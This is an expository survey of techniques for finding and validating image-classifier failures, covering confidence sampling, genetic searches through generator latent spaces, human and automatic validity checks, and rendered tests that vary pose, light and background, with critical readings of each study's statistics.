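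The removal tests show that a cylinder caused both errors, but they don't show that the cylinder is a spurious feature. CLEVR's program chooses shapes, colours and positions at random, so red cylinders are no more common beside spheres than elsewhere in the training images. The classifier confused one shape with another. A developer could address this by training on more cylinders seen from awkward angles, whereas fixing a reliance on a spurious feature requires training images that separate the feature from the class.

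The same goes for the digits and clothes. A thin 8 resembles a 1, and a chunky shoe in a 28 × 28 greyscale picture is a compact blob, like many bags. MNIST and Fashion-MNIST show one item on a plain background, so a classifier has no surroundings to rely on. A fault like the one with the bird feeder could hardly arise on these datasets, so its absence from Booth and colleagues' results isn't evidence that sampling would miss it elsewhere.

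Models trained on CLEVR can learn spurious features if its makers build in a correlation between unrelated properties. One version of the dataset gives cubes and cylinders separate colour palettes. Johnson and colleagues trained models on this version to answer questions about scenes. When they swapped the palettes, one model's accuracy on questions about the colour of cubes and cylinders fell from 85 to 51 per cent. All the models did about as well as before on spheres, which had kept all eight colours. The models had therefore learned to link shape and colour.

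It is less certain whether the models relied on shape to identify colour or on colour to identify shape. Johnson and colleagues infer that the models had learned strong biases about the colours of objects. But to answer "what colour is the cube?", a model must first find the cube, and it could fail at that step instead. *Transparency by Design* (2018) tested shape and colour recognition separately in another model. That model recognised colours on any shape but could identify shapes only in colours in which it had seen them during training, so colour was a spurious feature for shape and not the reverse. Johnson and colleagues' models differ in design and may have failed differently, and their accuracy figures alone are not enough to tell.

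Bayes-TrEx could also search for this fault. The experimenter would take a classifier trained on the first palette, render cylinders in that palette's cube colours, and sample scenes that have no cubes but are classified with high confidence as containing one. Rendering the cylinder again in red would then test whether its colour caused the error.

### Shapes and clothes that the classifier never trained on

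For the overlapping distribution, Booth and colleagues kept CLEVR's cylinders and spheres but replaced its cubes with cones, a shape new to the classifier. They found one scene that the classifier was 98.5 per cent confident contained one cube, and another that it was 92.5 per cent confident contained five. Saliency maps highlighted the cones. Neither scene contained a cube, so both predictions were errors, even though the classifier had no output for cones.

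Leaving out cylinders or spheres instead gave similar results. The classifier can therefore mistake a cone for any of the three shapes it knows. The samples don't show which mistake is most common, because each run targets only one. Rendering a few hundred random scenes with cones and counting the classifier's answers would show that.

In the disjoint experiments, the classifier and the generator were trained on entirely different classes. One classifier trained on the digits 0, 1, 3, 6 and 9, and the generator on 2, 4, 5, 7 and 8. For several of the classifier's digits, the sampler found images that it classified with about 0.99 confidence, and samples targeting "6" averaged 1.00. Few of these predictions made visual sense, which Booth and colleagues put down to how different the digits look. Some of the mistakes on clothes were reasonable, such as labelling sneakers, which were absent from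 the classifier's training data, as sandals or ankle boots. But the classifier also labelled various bags as sandals, shirts and ankle boots.

None of the classifier's five labels is correct for these images, but it must still divide its probability among them. It should have low confidence in every class when shown a bag, so the samples show that confidence is a poor warning of unfamiliar input. They do not show how poor, because the sampler could return much the same pictures even if the classifier gave 0.99 to only one bag in 10,000 and spread its probability over the classes for the rest.

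### A domain-adapted classifier and its confident mistakes

Domain adaptation adjusts a classifier to a new kind of picture without labels for the new pictures. Booth and colleagues repeated a 2017 experiment by Tzeng and colleagues, who had proposed adversarial discriminative domain adaptation. The baseline classifier trained only on labelled house numbers from SVHN. The adapted classifier also used MNIST digits without their labels. On MNIST, the baseline was 61 per cent accurate and the adapted classifier 71 per cent.

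For each classifier, they then sampled MNIST-style digits from an adversarial network, aiming for images the classifier would assign to a given digit with certainty, and labelled ten images per digit by hand. The baseline did better on these images.

| Digit predicted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, correct out of 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 10 | 7 | 80 of 100 |
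| Adapted, correct out of 10 | 9 | 0 | 8 | 9 | 2 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 72 of 100 |

Booth and colleagues take this to suggest that adaptation made the classifier more overconfident. With 100 images per classifier, the standard error of an accuracy p is √(p(1 − p)/100), or 0.040 for the baseline and 0.045 for the adapted classifier. The standard error of the difference is √(0.040² + 0.045²) = 0.060. The observed difference of 0.08 is 1.3 times its standard error, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.04 to 0.20. Two equally accurate classifiers would show a difference at least this large about 18 per cent of the time.

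Fixing the number of images per digit reduces the standard error slightly, to about 0.05, but the difference is still not significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The calculation also treats the images as independent, which is a bigger concern because images from one Markov chain often resemble each other. All ten images that the adapted classifier labelled as 1 were really 0s, and they may amount to little more than one observation. That digit alone accounts for six of the eight additional errors, and without it the score is 74 to 72 out of 90. A more cautious calculation that treats each digit as a single observation gives a standard error of 0.08, the same size as the difference.

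The samples support two other conclusions better. Both classifiers are overconfident on these images. They were almost certain every time, but the baseline was wrong on 20 per cent and the adapted classifier on 28 per cent. High confidence also seems to be a better sign of a correct answer for the baseline than for the adapted classifier. The baseline's accuracy was 61 per cent on all of MNIST and 80 per cent on the confident samples, while the adapted classifier's barely changed, from 71 to 72 per cent. This evidence also depends on the ten false 1s, and it compares real digits with generated ones.

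The adaptation method may cause the false 1s. It trains the network until a discriminator can no longer distinguish the features of MNIST digits from those of house numbers. This matches the two collections as a whole but doesn't force each digit to match its own counterpart, so MNIST's 0s can end up among the house-number 1s.

*Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation* (2020) provides much broader evidence for Booth and colleagues' claim. It compared nine adaptation methods with classifiers trained only on the original domain, using several collections of object pictures. Adaptation raised accuracy but also raised the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy when predictions are grouped by confidence. The claim is therefore probably right in general, although the 100 images per classifier add little evidence for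 it.

MNIST also allows a more direct test, because its test images have labels. One could collect all the real test digits on which each classifier is at least 95 per cent confident and count the mistakes. In practice, people adapt classifiers to unlabelled images, and then, as *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out, they can compute confidence but not accuracy. The paper proposes estimating accuracy by scaling down each confidence group's accuracy on the original domain. If overall accuracy falls from 90 per cent to an estimated 60, a group that used to be 96 per cent accurate counts as 64 per cent accurate. Because this method scales every group by the same factor, it would miss a classifier that goes wrong mainly when it is confident. Labelling a few hundred confident images by hand would catch that problem, and a sampler can supply the images.

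### Comparison with the test sets

Booth and colleagues also searched the test sets for ambiguous images, as an alternative to sampling. In MNIST they found 12, covering 10 pairs of digits, while the sampler covered 38 pairs. In Fashion-MNIST they found 162, covering 12 pairs of classes, while the sampler covered 28. The sampler therefore reached more of the boundaries between classes. But the digits it produced with the autoencoder were blurry, so many of the extra MNIST pairs may be ambiguous only for a kind of digit that MNIST does not contain.

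The CLEVR test set of 15,000 scenes contained 5 confident mistakes for "one sphere", 8 for "one cube", 15 for "one cylinder" and none for "two cylinders". The sampler found a scene with no cylinders that the classifier was 90.2 per cent confident contained two. This is the best case for sampling, because the test set had no such example and the scene descriptions rule out wrong labels.

The MNIST comparison depends on Booth and colleagues' own relabelling, in which they rejected the official label for 60 of the 84 confident "errors". That number seems too high, because the best classifier on MNIST's web page disagrees with only 23 official labels, so it must agree with at least 37 of the 60. A classifier is unlikely to reproduce clerical errors on images it has never seen, so many of the 60 digits are probably badly written, and their official labels are defensible. In that case, well over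 24 of the 84 could be genuine classifier errors.

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) uses a stricter procedure for such cases. Five paid workers reviewed each suspect image and could choose the official label, the suggested one, both or neither. The official label counted as wrong only if fewer than three of them said the image showed the official class. Images without a majority answer went into a separate category, where many of the disputed digits might belong.

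On Fashion-MNIST, the classifier was confidently wrong on 802 test images. Booth and colleagues relabelled up to ten per class, 93 in all, and judged 51 to be genuine mistakes. If that share held throughout, the test set would contain roughly 440 genuine mistakes to study without generating any images.

They also report that the test set did not reveal the confusion between bags and ankle boots, because no test bag had received that label. This comparison is fair only if the same classifier produced both results. The classifier that labelled bags as ankle boots had never trained on bags. One trained on all ten classes would have learned to recognise them, so its results on test bags would not be evidence about the first classifier.

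## Searching a generator for misclassified images, and checking that they are valid

Software testers usually want one misclassified image from each of many starting points, which is simpler than a set of samples with a chosen confidence. They start from an image that the classifier gets right, change its latent vector little by little, and stop as soon as the prediction changes. This requires no prior or derivatives, and with large enough steps it almost always changes the prediction. But many of the "failures" are images that nobody could classify or that the classifier has labeled correctly.

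### A genetic search through latent vectors

Maryam and colleagues use a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates and repeatedly breeds new ones from the best. The candidates here are latent vectors. The program tries to make this score as small as possible:

score = confidence in the expected class − highest confidence in any other class

The score is positive while the classifier is right and negative once it is wrong. The search runs as follows:

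1. Generate an image from a seed vector. If the classifier does not assign it to the expected class, drop the seed.
2. Make 25 copies of the seed vector and mutate each one by adding δ·ε, where ε is a list of standard normal random numbers and δ is the step size.
3. Generate the 25 images, run the classifier and compute the scores. If the best score is negative, return that image and stop.
4. If the best score is the same as in the last round, double δ. Otherwise set δ back to its initial value.
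5. Keep the 10 best vectors and breed 15 more. For each, pick two of the ten at random, join the first part of one to the second part of the other, and mutate the result.
6. Clamp every number in the new vectors to the range observed during the generator's training, and return to step 3, for at most 250 rounds.

Here is an example with invented numbers, starting from a handwritten 9.

| Round | Confidence in "9" | Highest other confidence | Best score | Step size for the next round |
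|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0.70 | 0.20 ("4") | 0.50 | δ |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.25 ("4") | 0.41 | δ |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.25 ("4") | 0.41 | 2δ |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.25 ("4") | 0.41 | 4δ |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.49 ("4") | −0.03 | stop |

In rounds 2 and 3 none of the new vectors beats the best old one, so the program takes larger steps until one does. Ten such rounds in a row would multiply the step size δ by 1,024, so even a search with a tiny initial step can end in a large jump. The initial step still matters, because any improvement, however small, resets δ to its initial value. Maryam and colleagues tried initial steps of one ten-thousandth and one thousandth of the range of the latent numbers. The search through their adversarial network's MNIST digits succeeded for 8 of 99 seeds with the smaller step and 96 with the larger.

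The search in the example ends on an image that the classifier gets only barely wrong. Because the search stops as soon as the prediction changes, it tends to return near ties, whereas a user of Bayes-TrEx can ask for a confident mistake. A tester who wants a confident mistake from this search could let it continue until the score drops below, say, −0.9.

The score does not require the image to remain a 9, so turning the 9 into a 4 lowers it just as well as finding a 9 that the classifier misreads. As the 9 changes into a 4, any classifier that recognises both digits must switch from one to the other at some point. The switch is a fault only if a person would still read the image as a 9 at that point.

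Maryam and colleagues rely on the generator to prevent this. Their adversarial networks take the intended class as an extra input, and their diffusion model takes a text prompt that names it. Clamping the latent numbers is meant to keep the images realistic, but it is a loose constraint when there are many numbers. A standard normal vector with 100 entries has a squared length of about 100, give or take 14. The clamp would allow a vector whose entries all equal 2, although its squared length is 400 and the generator would almost never have received one like it in training.

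The prompt also constrains the image only loosely. Stable Diffusion has a guidance setting that controls how closely the image follows the prompt. Maryam and colleagues set it to 3.5 for the seeds but 1.4 for the mutated vectors. Lowering the guidance could change an image even without any mutation. Generating each seed again at 1.4 without mutating it would show how many of the diffusion model's failures came from the lower setting.

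### Natural adversarial examples and SINVAD

Searching latent vectors grew out of work on adversarial examples, which are images with small pixel changes designed to make a classifier err. These changes look like noise that a camera is unlikely to produce, so they explain little about mistakes in ordinary use. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, instead searched the latent space of a generative adversarial network. They trained an extra network to find the latent vector of a real digit, then drew random vectors at slowly increasing distances from it until one produced an image that changed the classifier's prediction. In one example, dimming the vertical stroke of a 5 made the classifier read it as a 3. In a small survey, people judged these changes more natural than those of a standard pixel attack 78 per cent of the time.

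Comparing the original digit with the altered one suggests a cause for the misclassification, such as a faint stroke. This comparison isn't possible for failures found without a starting image. But the latent search usually changes several strokes at once, so the comparison alone doesn't show which change caused the misclassification.

Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020) brought the approach to software testing in *SINVAD*, using a variational autoencoder as the generator. They first compared searching the autoencoder's latent space with searching over pixels. Both searches targeted the same value of "surprise", a measure of how unusual the classifier's internal activity is, and did about equally well. The pixel search produced static, while the latent search produced something close to a digit.

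Kang and colleagues' genetic algorithm uses a different score, which rules out every vector that leaves the prediction unchanged and favours those of the rest that are closest to the original image's vector. This steers the search towards images near the original digit, but it doesn't guarantee that the original label still fits. Their own example of a result could be a 4 or a 9. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025) applies this kind of search to adversarial networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, with varied images as an explicit goal.

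### Invalid images and changed labels

A reported failure is false if the image is invalid or its correct label has changed. An image that began as a 9 may have broken up into loose strokes that no reader would take for a digit, so no label is correct. It may also have become a clear 4, in which case the classifier is right to label it a 4.

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, define a valid input as one to which a person can confidently assign a label from the classifier's task. They distinguish validity from realism. A clumsily edited photograph of a dog can look unreal and still be valid for an animal classifier, while a flawless photograph of a car is invalid, even though the classifier will still assign it an animal label.

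The image that could be a 4 or a 9 is hard to assign to either kind of false failure. It is arguably invalid by Riccio and Tonella's definition, since nobody can label it with confidence. But Riccio and Tonella, like Maryam and colleagues, asked two people about each image and counted it as valid if both chose some class, so an image that one person calls a 4 and the other a 9 seems to count as valid.

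### How often people reject the failures

Riccio and Tonella tested five generators. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change the pixels of existing images. SINVAD changes latent vectors, and Feature Perturbations changes the values inside the first layers of a generative adversarial network. DeepJanus converts a digit into a vector drawing, moves its control points and turns it back into pixels. Riccio and Tonella collected 100 misclassified images from each generator for MNIST, 100 for SVHN and 20 for ImageNet. They left DeepJanus out of the ImageNet test because it had no suitable way to represent a photograph. Every search was for a misclassified 5 in MNIST and SVHN, and for a misclassified pizza in ImageNet. They recruited 220 assessors through Amazon's crowdsourcing service, who chose a class for each image or said that it showed none.

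In each cell of the table, the first figure is the percentage of images that people judged valid, and the second is the percentage of those valid images that kept their label.

| Generator | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81 / 92 | 77 / 79 | 90 / 94 |
| DLFuzz | 100 / 99 | 96 / 50 | 100 / 95 |
| SINVAD | 100 / 58 | 90 / 9 | 60 / 83 |
| Feature Perturbations | 99 / 54 | 81 / 46 | 100 / 100 |
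| DeepJanus | 100 / 93 | 61 / 9 | – |

On MNIST, both generative methods made images that nearly everyone recognised as digits, but over 40 per cent of them were no longer 5s. The most extreme results came from SINVAD on SVHN, where nine in ten images passed as house numbers, but nine in ten of those showed the wrong number. A tester who checked only for validity would have accepted these wrong numbers. Riccio and Tonella suspect that SINVAD changed the numbers because, unlike Feature Perturbations, it does not limit the values it changes.

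The assessors probably misread some of the SVHN images counted as having lost their label. DLFuzz adds only slight noise to a photograph, which is unlikely to turn a 5 into another digit, yet half of its valid images lost their label. The images are tiny and often include parts of neighbouring digits. Including unaltered seed images in the survey would show how often people misread those. The ImageNet figures are based on very few images. For example, the two assessors agreed on the validity of only ten of SINVAD's twenty images, and judged six of those ten valid.

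Maryam and colleagues used nearly the same survey with 364 assessors, but they kept the search fixed and varied the generator. They ran it on five tasks, namely MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and two ImageNet classes, from 100 seeds for each generator and task. They report validity and label preservation separately. A tester needs the share of all misclassified images that pass both checks, which follows from their counts. These are the results for the larger initial step:

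| Task | Variational autoencoder | Adversarial network | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 36 of 99 (36%) | 42 of 96 (44%) | 12 of 87 (14%) |
| SVHN | 8 of 66 (12%) | 15 of 83 (18%) | 4 of 95 (4%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 of 39 (10%) | 5 of 69 (7%) | 37 of 87 (43%) |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 9 of 14 (64%) | 23 of 85 (27%) | 46 of 87 (53%) |
| ImageNet, pizza | 15 of 25 (60%) | 44 of 99 (44%) | 63 of 73 (86%) |

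Of 1,104 failures, 363 were genuine, or about a third. The real share may be a little higher, because the total includes images whose validity the assessors disagreed on. No generator did best on every dataset. On CIFAR-10, the diffusion model produced 37 genuine failures and the adversarial network produced 5. That is about seven times as many, although the paper's text reports an advantage of up to 32 times. On the digits, the diffusion model did worst, even though it was by far the slowest.

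The autoencoder's high percentages on ImageNet are also misleading because only 14 of its 100 teddy bears were good enough for the classifier to recognise at the start. The whole run yielded nine genuine failures, compared with 46 for the diffusion model. Naming the class in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the image will keep that label, since only 56 per cent of the diffusion model's valid teddy-bear failures still passed as teddy bears.

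Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger steps harm validity or labels. That is a fair summary of the pooled results, in which the share of genuine failures was 38 per cent with the smaller step and 33 per cent with the larger. For the diffusion model on SVHN, however, the share fell from 15 of 66 with the smaller step to 4 of 95 with the larger.

### Automatic validators

Checking every image by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers have tried to automate it. Riccio and Tonella tested two automated validators, DAIV and SelfOracle. Both train a variational autoencoder on the classifier's training images and reject any image whose reconstruction error exceeds a threshold, on the assumption that a high error indicates an unfamiliar kind of image. DAIV chooses the threshold that best separates the training images from a set of images from another domain. SelfOracle fits a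 curve to the reconstruction errors on the training images and sets the threshold so that only a chosen fraction of such images, here 0.01 per cent, would exceed it.

The validators agreed with people on 78 per cent of images on average, which Riccio and Tonella call a good match. But high agreement doesn't show that a validator can detect invalid images. Most of the images were valid, so a validator that accepted everything would also agree with people most of the time. On ImageNet, both validators accepted all 80 images, so their 87 per cent agreement is just the share that people found valid.

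The validators do even worse on images found by searching a generative model. Across the three datasets, people judged 26 of the images from SINVAD and Feature Perturbations to be invalid, and both validators accepted all 26. Most of the invalid images that the validators correctly rejected came from DeepJanus on SVHN. They rejected almost all of its plain black-and-white digits, including 46 that people could read.

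A plausible reason is that a generator trained on the same images as the validator reproduces their textures and edges, which the validator's autoencoder can rebuild whether or not they form an object. Such an autoencoder also can't detect a changed label, because a clean 4 is an ordinary MNIST digit whatever its intended label. On this evidence, testers should not use either validator to filter the results of a latent search.

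If nobody checks that the generated images are valid, the failure count can be meaningless. In *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators*, Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2025) compared SINVAD with three other generators: DeepHunter, DeepFault and AdvGAN. For each generator, they measured the share of correctly classified test images that it could turn into misclassified ones.

| Generator | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
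|---|---|---|---|
| DeepHunter | 71.4% | 72.0% | 34.0% |
| DeepFault | 1.0% | 90.0% | 42.6% |
| AdvGAN | 99.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| SINVAD | 89.0% | 52.3% | 100.0% |

SINVAD did not work on ImageNet, even though it has the best score there. Mzoughi and colleagues could not adapt its autoencoder to the larger photographs, and it produced invalid images such as plain black ones. The classifier has to assign a black image to one of 1,000 classes, which will almost never be the original photograph's class, so even a perfect classifier would score close to 100 per cent "failures" on this test. The problem is the autoencoder rather than the search, since Riccio and Tonella got some usable images when they ran SINVAD on ImageNet with a large generative adversarial network instead.

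Mzoughi and colleagues used LPIPS instead of asking people whether the images were valid. LPIPS measures how different two images are by comparing a neural network's internal features for each, and they treated a small distance from the original as a sign of naturalness. They conclude that generators with higher failure rates make less natural images. The pattern is visible on ImageNet but not on MNIST, where AdvGAN had both the highest failure rate and the smallest distance. A clear 9 also scores as less natural if it is written in a different style from the original.

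A more promising approach is to automate only the easy cases. In *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025) compare each altered image with its original on 13 measures of similarity, and use these to train a small classifier to predict whether a person would accept the alteration. When the classifier's confidence is too low, a person labels some of the doubtful images and the classifier is retrained, a process called active learning. This method reached 96 per cent accuracy on 6,493 power-grid pictures with added rain, fog or snow, with people labelling 19.5 per cent of the images. On 1,574 altered CIFAR-10 pictures, people had to label 48.8 per cent to reach the same accuracy.

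These accuracies include the hand-labelled images, which count as correct by definition. On CIFAR-10, 80.7 per cent of the altered pictures were valid, so a tester who labelled 48.8 per cent at random and accepted the rest would be right about 90 per cent of the time. The method reached 96 per cent, cutting the errors from about 10 per cent to 4, which is a useful gain but smaller than the accuracy alone suggests. With the same amount of hand-labelled data, it clearly outperformed a validator based only on an autoencoder's reconstruction error.

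Ghobari and colleagues counted a CIFAR-10 picture as valid only if people gave it the same label as the original, either "car" or "not a car". In principle, their method can therefore learn to detect changed labels too. But they tested it on effects such as frost and changes in brightness, which leave the object in place. A latent search can redraw the whole object, and similarity to the seed may then be a poor guide to whether an image of a 9 still shows a 9.

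### Keeping the search near typical images

Another approach is to make fewer bad images in the first place. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, use truncation, which pulls each latent vector w towards the average vector w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

With ψ = 1 the vector is unchanged, and with ψ = 0.6 it keeps 60 per cent of its distance from the average. Images near the average look more typical and more alike. The search then blends the vector for the intended class with the vector for a rival class, and looks for the smallest blend that changes the prediction. The search stopped at 25 changed predictions for each setting, and two annotators viewed the resulting images.

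On MNIST the annotators accepted 11 of the 25 images without truncation and 20 with ψ = 0.6. That difference is probably real, although 0.6 was the best of five values tried. On CIFAR-10 the number rose from 13 to 17, which could easily be chance. Fashion-MNIST had little room to improve, since the annotators accepted 23 of 25 without truncation.

Annotators answered yes or no to whether each image was a valid example of its intended class. This question checks validity and label preservation together, but it also tells annotators which answer to expect. Someone who has just read "9" may accept a figure they would have called a 4 if asked to choose among ten digits. The acceptance rates are therefore hard to compare with those from the larger surveys.

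Truncation also makes the generated images less varied. On MNIST, the average perceptual distance between accepted images fell by about a fifth at ψ = 0.6, and a search limited to typical images cannot find a classifier's mistakes on unusual handwriting. Merabishvili and colleagues therefore tried an adaptive version that lowers ψ only for seeds that need it. On MNIST, it found 15 accepted failures from 161 seeds, compared with 20 from 455 seeds at the fixed setting, and the images were more varied. The adaptive version brought no clear benefit on CIFAR-10.

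### Why better classifiers yield more false failures

Like sampling, a latent search tends to produce a larger share of false failures for a better classifier. If the classifier is weak, the search soon finds a clear 9 that it misclassifies. A strong classifier classifies clear 9s correctly, so the search continues until the digit is ambiguous, broken or no longer a 9.

Zhao and colleagues provide some direct evidence that images that fool a more accurate classifier are less likely to be valid. They searched for natural adversarial examples against a random forest, a simple classifier built from decision trees, with 90.45 per cent accuracy, and against a small neural network with 98.71 per cent. On average, the latent vector had to move 1.24 units to change the forest's prediction and 1.61 to change the network's. They then showed people 20 digits altered to fool each classifier. People said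 that 88 per cent of the digits that fooled the forest looked handwritten, compared with 71 per cent of those that fooled the network. Riccio and Tonella report that in an earlier study of their own, failures were also more likely to be invalid for a high-quality system than for a low-quality one.

The survey by Zhao and colleagues was small, and the two classifiers differ in design as well as accuracy. But Zhao and colleagues also found that the latent distance rose with accuracy across 80 neural networks of various sizes, which strongly supports the first half of the explanation. Asking people to judge the images for all 80 networks would test the second half.

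Zhao and colleagues propose using the distance to rank classifiers without labelled images. This probably works for sensibly trained classifiers, but a large distance isn't good in itself. A classifier that answered "9" to everything would have an infinite distance, because its prediction would never change. A good classifier should change its answer once people start to see a 4.

Kang and colleagues used the failure count to compare classifiers, which is less affected by this problem. They measured how often a search starting from one digit could reach a prediction of another, in 1,000 attempts per pair. Then they deliberately mixed up some of the 0s and 1s in the training labels. The success rate between those two digits began to rise when only a few labels were wrong, while the error rate on the test set changed only after many were. Because the generator and search were the same for every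 classifier, a rise in the count is more likely to come from the classifier than from false failures.

### What to report besides the number of failures

The most useful addition is the number of images that survive each stage. Maryam and colleagues' figures for MNIST, with the larger step, show why:

| Stage | Adversarial network | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds tried | 100 | 100 |
| Classified correctly at the start | 99 | 87 |
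| Misclassified after the search | 96 | 87 |
| Valid | 67 | 35 |
| Valid and still showing the intended digit | 42 | 12 |

The two generators are nearly equal in the third row, but the adversarial network is three and a half times as productive in the last row. The shares also need a margin of error because there are so few images. The diffusion model's share is 12 of 87, or 14 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 8 to 23 per cent.

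A tester should also report the classifier's confidence in the wrong class. A clear 9 classified as a 4 with confidence 0.49 is a different kind of fault from one classified as a 4 with confidence 0.99, and a search that stops at the first negative score will mostly find low-confidence errors. The tester should also report the search budget and step size, because changing the step size alone changed one result from 8 failures to 96.

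To give the human check a baseline, assessors should see some real test images and some unsearched seeds mixed in with the failures, without knowing which are which. If they reject a tenth of the real images, part of the rejection rate for the failures is due to the assessors. If they reject many of the seeds, the generator was producing poor images before the search began. Assessors should choose from the full list of classes, with an option for "none of these". The tester should report how often they disagreed, since the disputed images are often nearest to the boundary between two classes.

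## Building images in which one factor is changed or two cues conflict

Experimenters can identify the cause of a failure, which a latent search usually doesn't reveal, by building pairs of images that differ in only one known factor, such as the background. If the classifier's prediction changes between the two images, that factor caused the change. *PUG* (2023), which presents rendered image collections from Meta, gives the example of an elephant that a classifier recognises on a road but not in a museum. The elephant is the same 3D model in both pictures, so the surroundings must be responsible.

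The inference depends on nothing else changing, which is hard to arrange. Enlarging an object also hides more of the background, and pasting it into another photograph leaves rough edges. The result also holds only for the values at which the other factors were fixed. In *3DB*, Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) rendered an orange at different sizes in front of different backgrounds. The classifier usually recognised the orange at double size, but failed to when the background was one particular sunlit mountain scene. A test that varied only the size, or only the background, could easily have missed this failure.

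### Turning familiar objects to unfamiliar angles

Removing a cylinder from a CLEVR scene was a controlled test of this kind, but the objects were simple solids. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) ran controlled tests with realistic 3D models of 20 vehicles and 10 street objects, all from ImageNet classes. Six numbers set each object's pose, three for position and three for rotation. The background was a plain colour, the average of all ImageNet pixels. They tested Inception-v3, which is 77.45 per cent accurate on ImageNet photographs.

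They first rendered each object from 36 ordinary viewpoints. The classifier got 83.23 per cent of these images right, so the renders were about as easy to classify as photographs. They then drew poses at random, with every rotation equally likely. For the median object, the classifier was right on only 3.09 per cent of the images. Across all 30 objects, it assigned 990 of the 1,000 possible labels.

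The 3.09 per cent figure comes from a set of renders in which an upside-down school bus is as common as an upright one. Many objects were also far from the camera, and most of the correct predictions were for near ones. Alcorn and colleagues themselves say that classifying an object in an arbitrary pose is an ill-posed task. By showing people the same renders, we could learn how many of the errors a good classifier should have avoided.

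They also changed one pose parameter at a time. For each object, they took 100 random poses that the classifier had labeled correctly and tried 100 new values of each parameter. The table gives medians.

| Changed on its own | New values that caused an error | Smallest change that caused one |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 42% | 2 pixels |
| Vertical position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
| Distance from the camera | 81% | 5.4% of the object's area in the image |
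| Yaw (turning left or right) | 69% | 10.31° |
| Pitch (tipping forwards or back) | 83% | 8.02° |
| Roll (tilting sideways) | 81% | 9.17° |

The test started from random poses that the classifier happened to get right, and many were probably close to failure already. The result therefore doesn't show that tipping a normally photographed bus by 8 degrees will fool the classifier. Repeating the test from ordinary viewpoints would give a fairer figure.

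Random poses were enough to find errors, but Alcorn and colleagues also searched for poses that produced a chosen wrong label. Their renderer, like CLEVR's, doesn't provide derivatives, so they estimated them by changing the pose slightly in each direction and rendering the scene again. With each angle written as two numbers, this takes 18 renders per step, which is practical only because a pose is described by so few numbers. The search reached the chosen label in 92 per cent of attempts, compared with 78 per cent for random search.

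Poses that fooled Inception-v3 with at least 90 per cent confidence also fooled an older network, AlexNet, 99.9 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence of a shared weakness, because AlexNet also misclassified 99.67 per cent of random poses of the same objects. The wrong labels are better evidence, because another network, ResNet-50, gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 in 27.7 per cent of its errors, far more than chance would produce with 1,000 classes.

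Retraining AlexNet on random poses cut its error on those 30 objects to 6.7 per cent, but its error on seven new objects from the same classes was still 89.2 per cent. The network had mostly learned what those particular 3D models look like from every side.

### Varying light, size, background and texture

Alcorn and colleagues tested three levels of lighting and concluded that lighting made little difference, because accuracy typically varied by only 2.29 percentage points. But accuracy was already about 3 per cent, so it could hardly fall further. In contrast, *PUG* reports that lighting is the factor on which every classifier does worst in its main test for ImageNet classifiers. The test uses 724 objects from 151 classes, rendered with the Unreal video-game engine.

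| Classifier | ImageNet photographs | Object turned (yaw) | Size | Texture | Background | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.5% | 38.0% | 35.7% | 27.0% | 29.5% | 13.6% |
| ViT-Base | 84.3% | 38.0% | 33.0% | 28.5% | 26.6% | 4.1% |
| Swin | 83.6% | 56.9% | 52.9% | 40.1% | 42.0% | 19.1% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 72.8% | 51.8% | 50.6% | 41.1% | 33.0% | 4.3% |

ViT-Base and Swin are both transformers, networks that relate patches of an image to each other. They are almost equally accurate on photographs, yet Swin does much better on the renders for every factor. Across the 11 models tested, accuracy on ImageNet did not significantly predict accuracy on the renders.

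The columns are harder to interpret than the rows. ResNet-50's 35.7 per cent accuracy for size may partly reflect difficulty with renders of any size. Subtracting it from the accuracy on unaltered renders, instead of on photographs, would isolate the effect of size. The column results also depend on how extreme the chosen values were. If some of the seven light levels left the object barely visible, low accuracy would not indicate a flaw in the classifier.

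The collection varies one factor at a time, which takes 122 images per object. Rendering every combination would take about 6.6 billion images, or 210 years on one graphics card at one second per image. Without those combinations, the collection can't reveal the effects of pairings like the large orange in front of the mountains. A companion collection of 70 animals includes every combination of far fewer settings, for a total of 215,040 images.

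Leclerc and colleagues let the user choose which factors to combine and how to search them. They used the rendering program Blender to test ResNet-18, a small network with 69.8 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, on objects from 16 classes. One experiment placed a coffee mug in 408 different surroundings. The network did best against skies, fields and mountains and worst indoors and in cities, whereas a classifier that relied on familiar context should do best indoors, where mugs usually are. Backgrounds with more edges produced more errors, so clutter is the likelier explanation. When the mug was in front of a pond, "birdhouse" was one of the most common wrong answers, though there was no birdhouse in the scene. A fall in accuracy on a new background can therefore mean either that the classifier has lost a contextual clue or that the object is harder to pick out.

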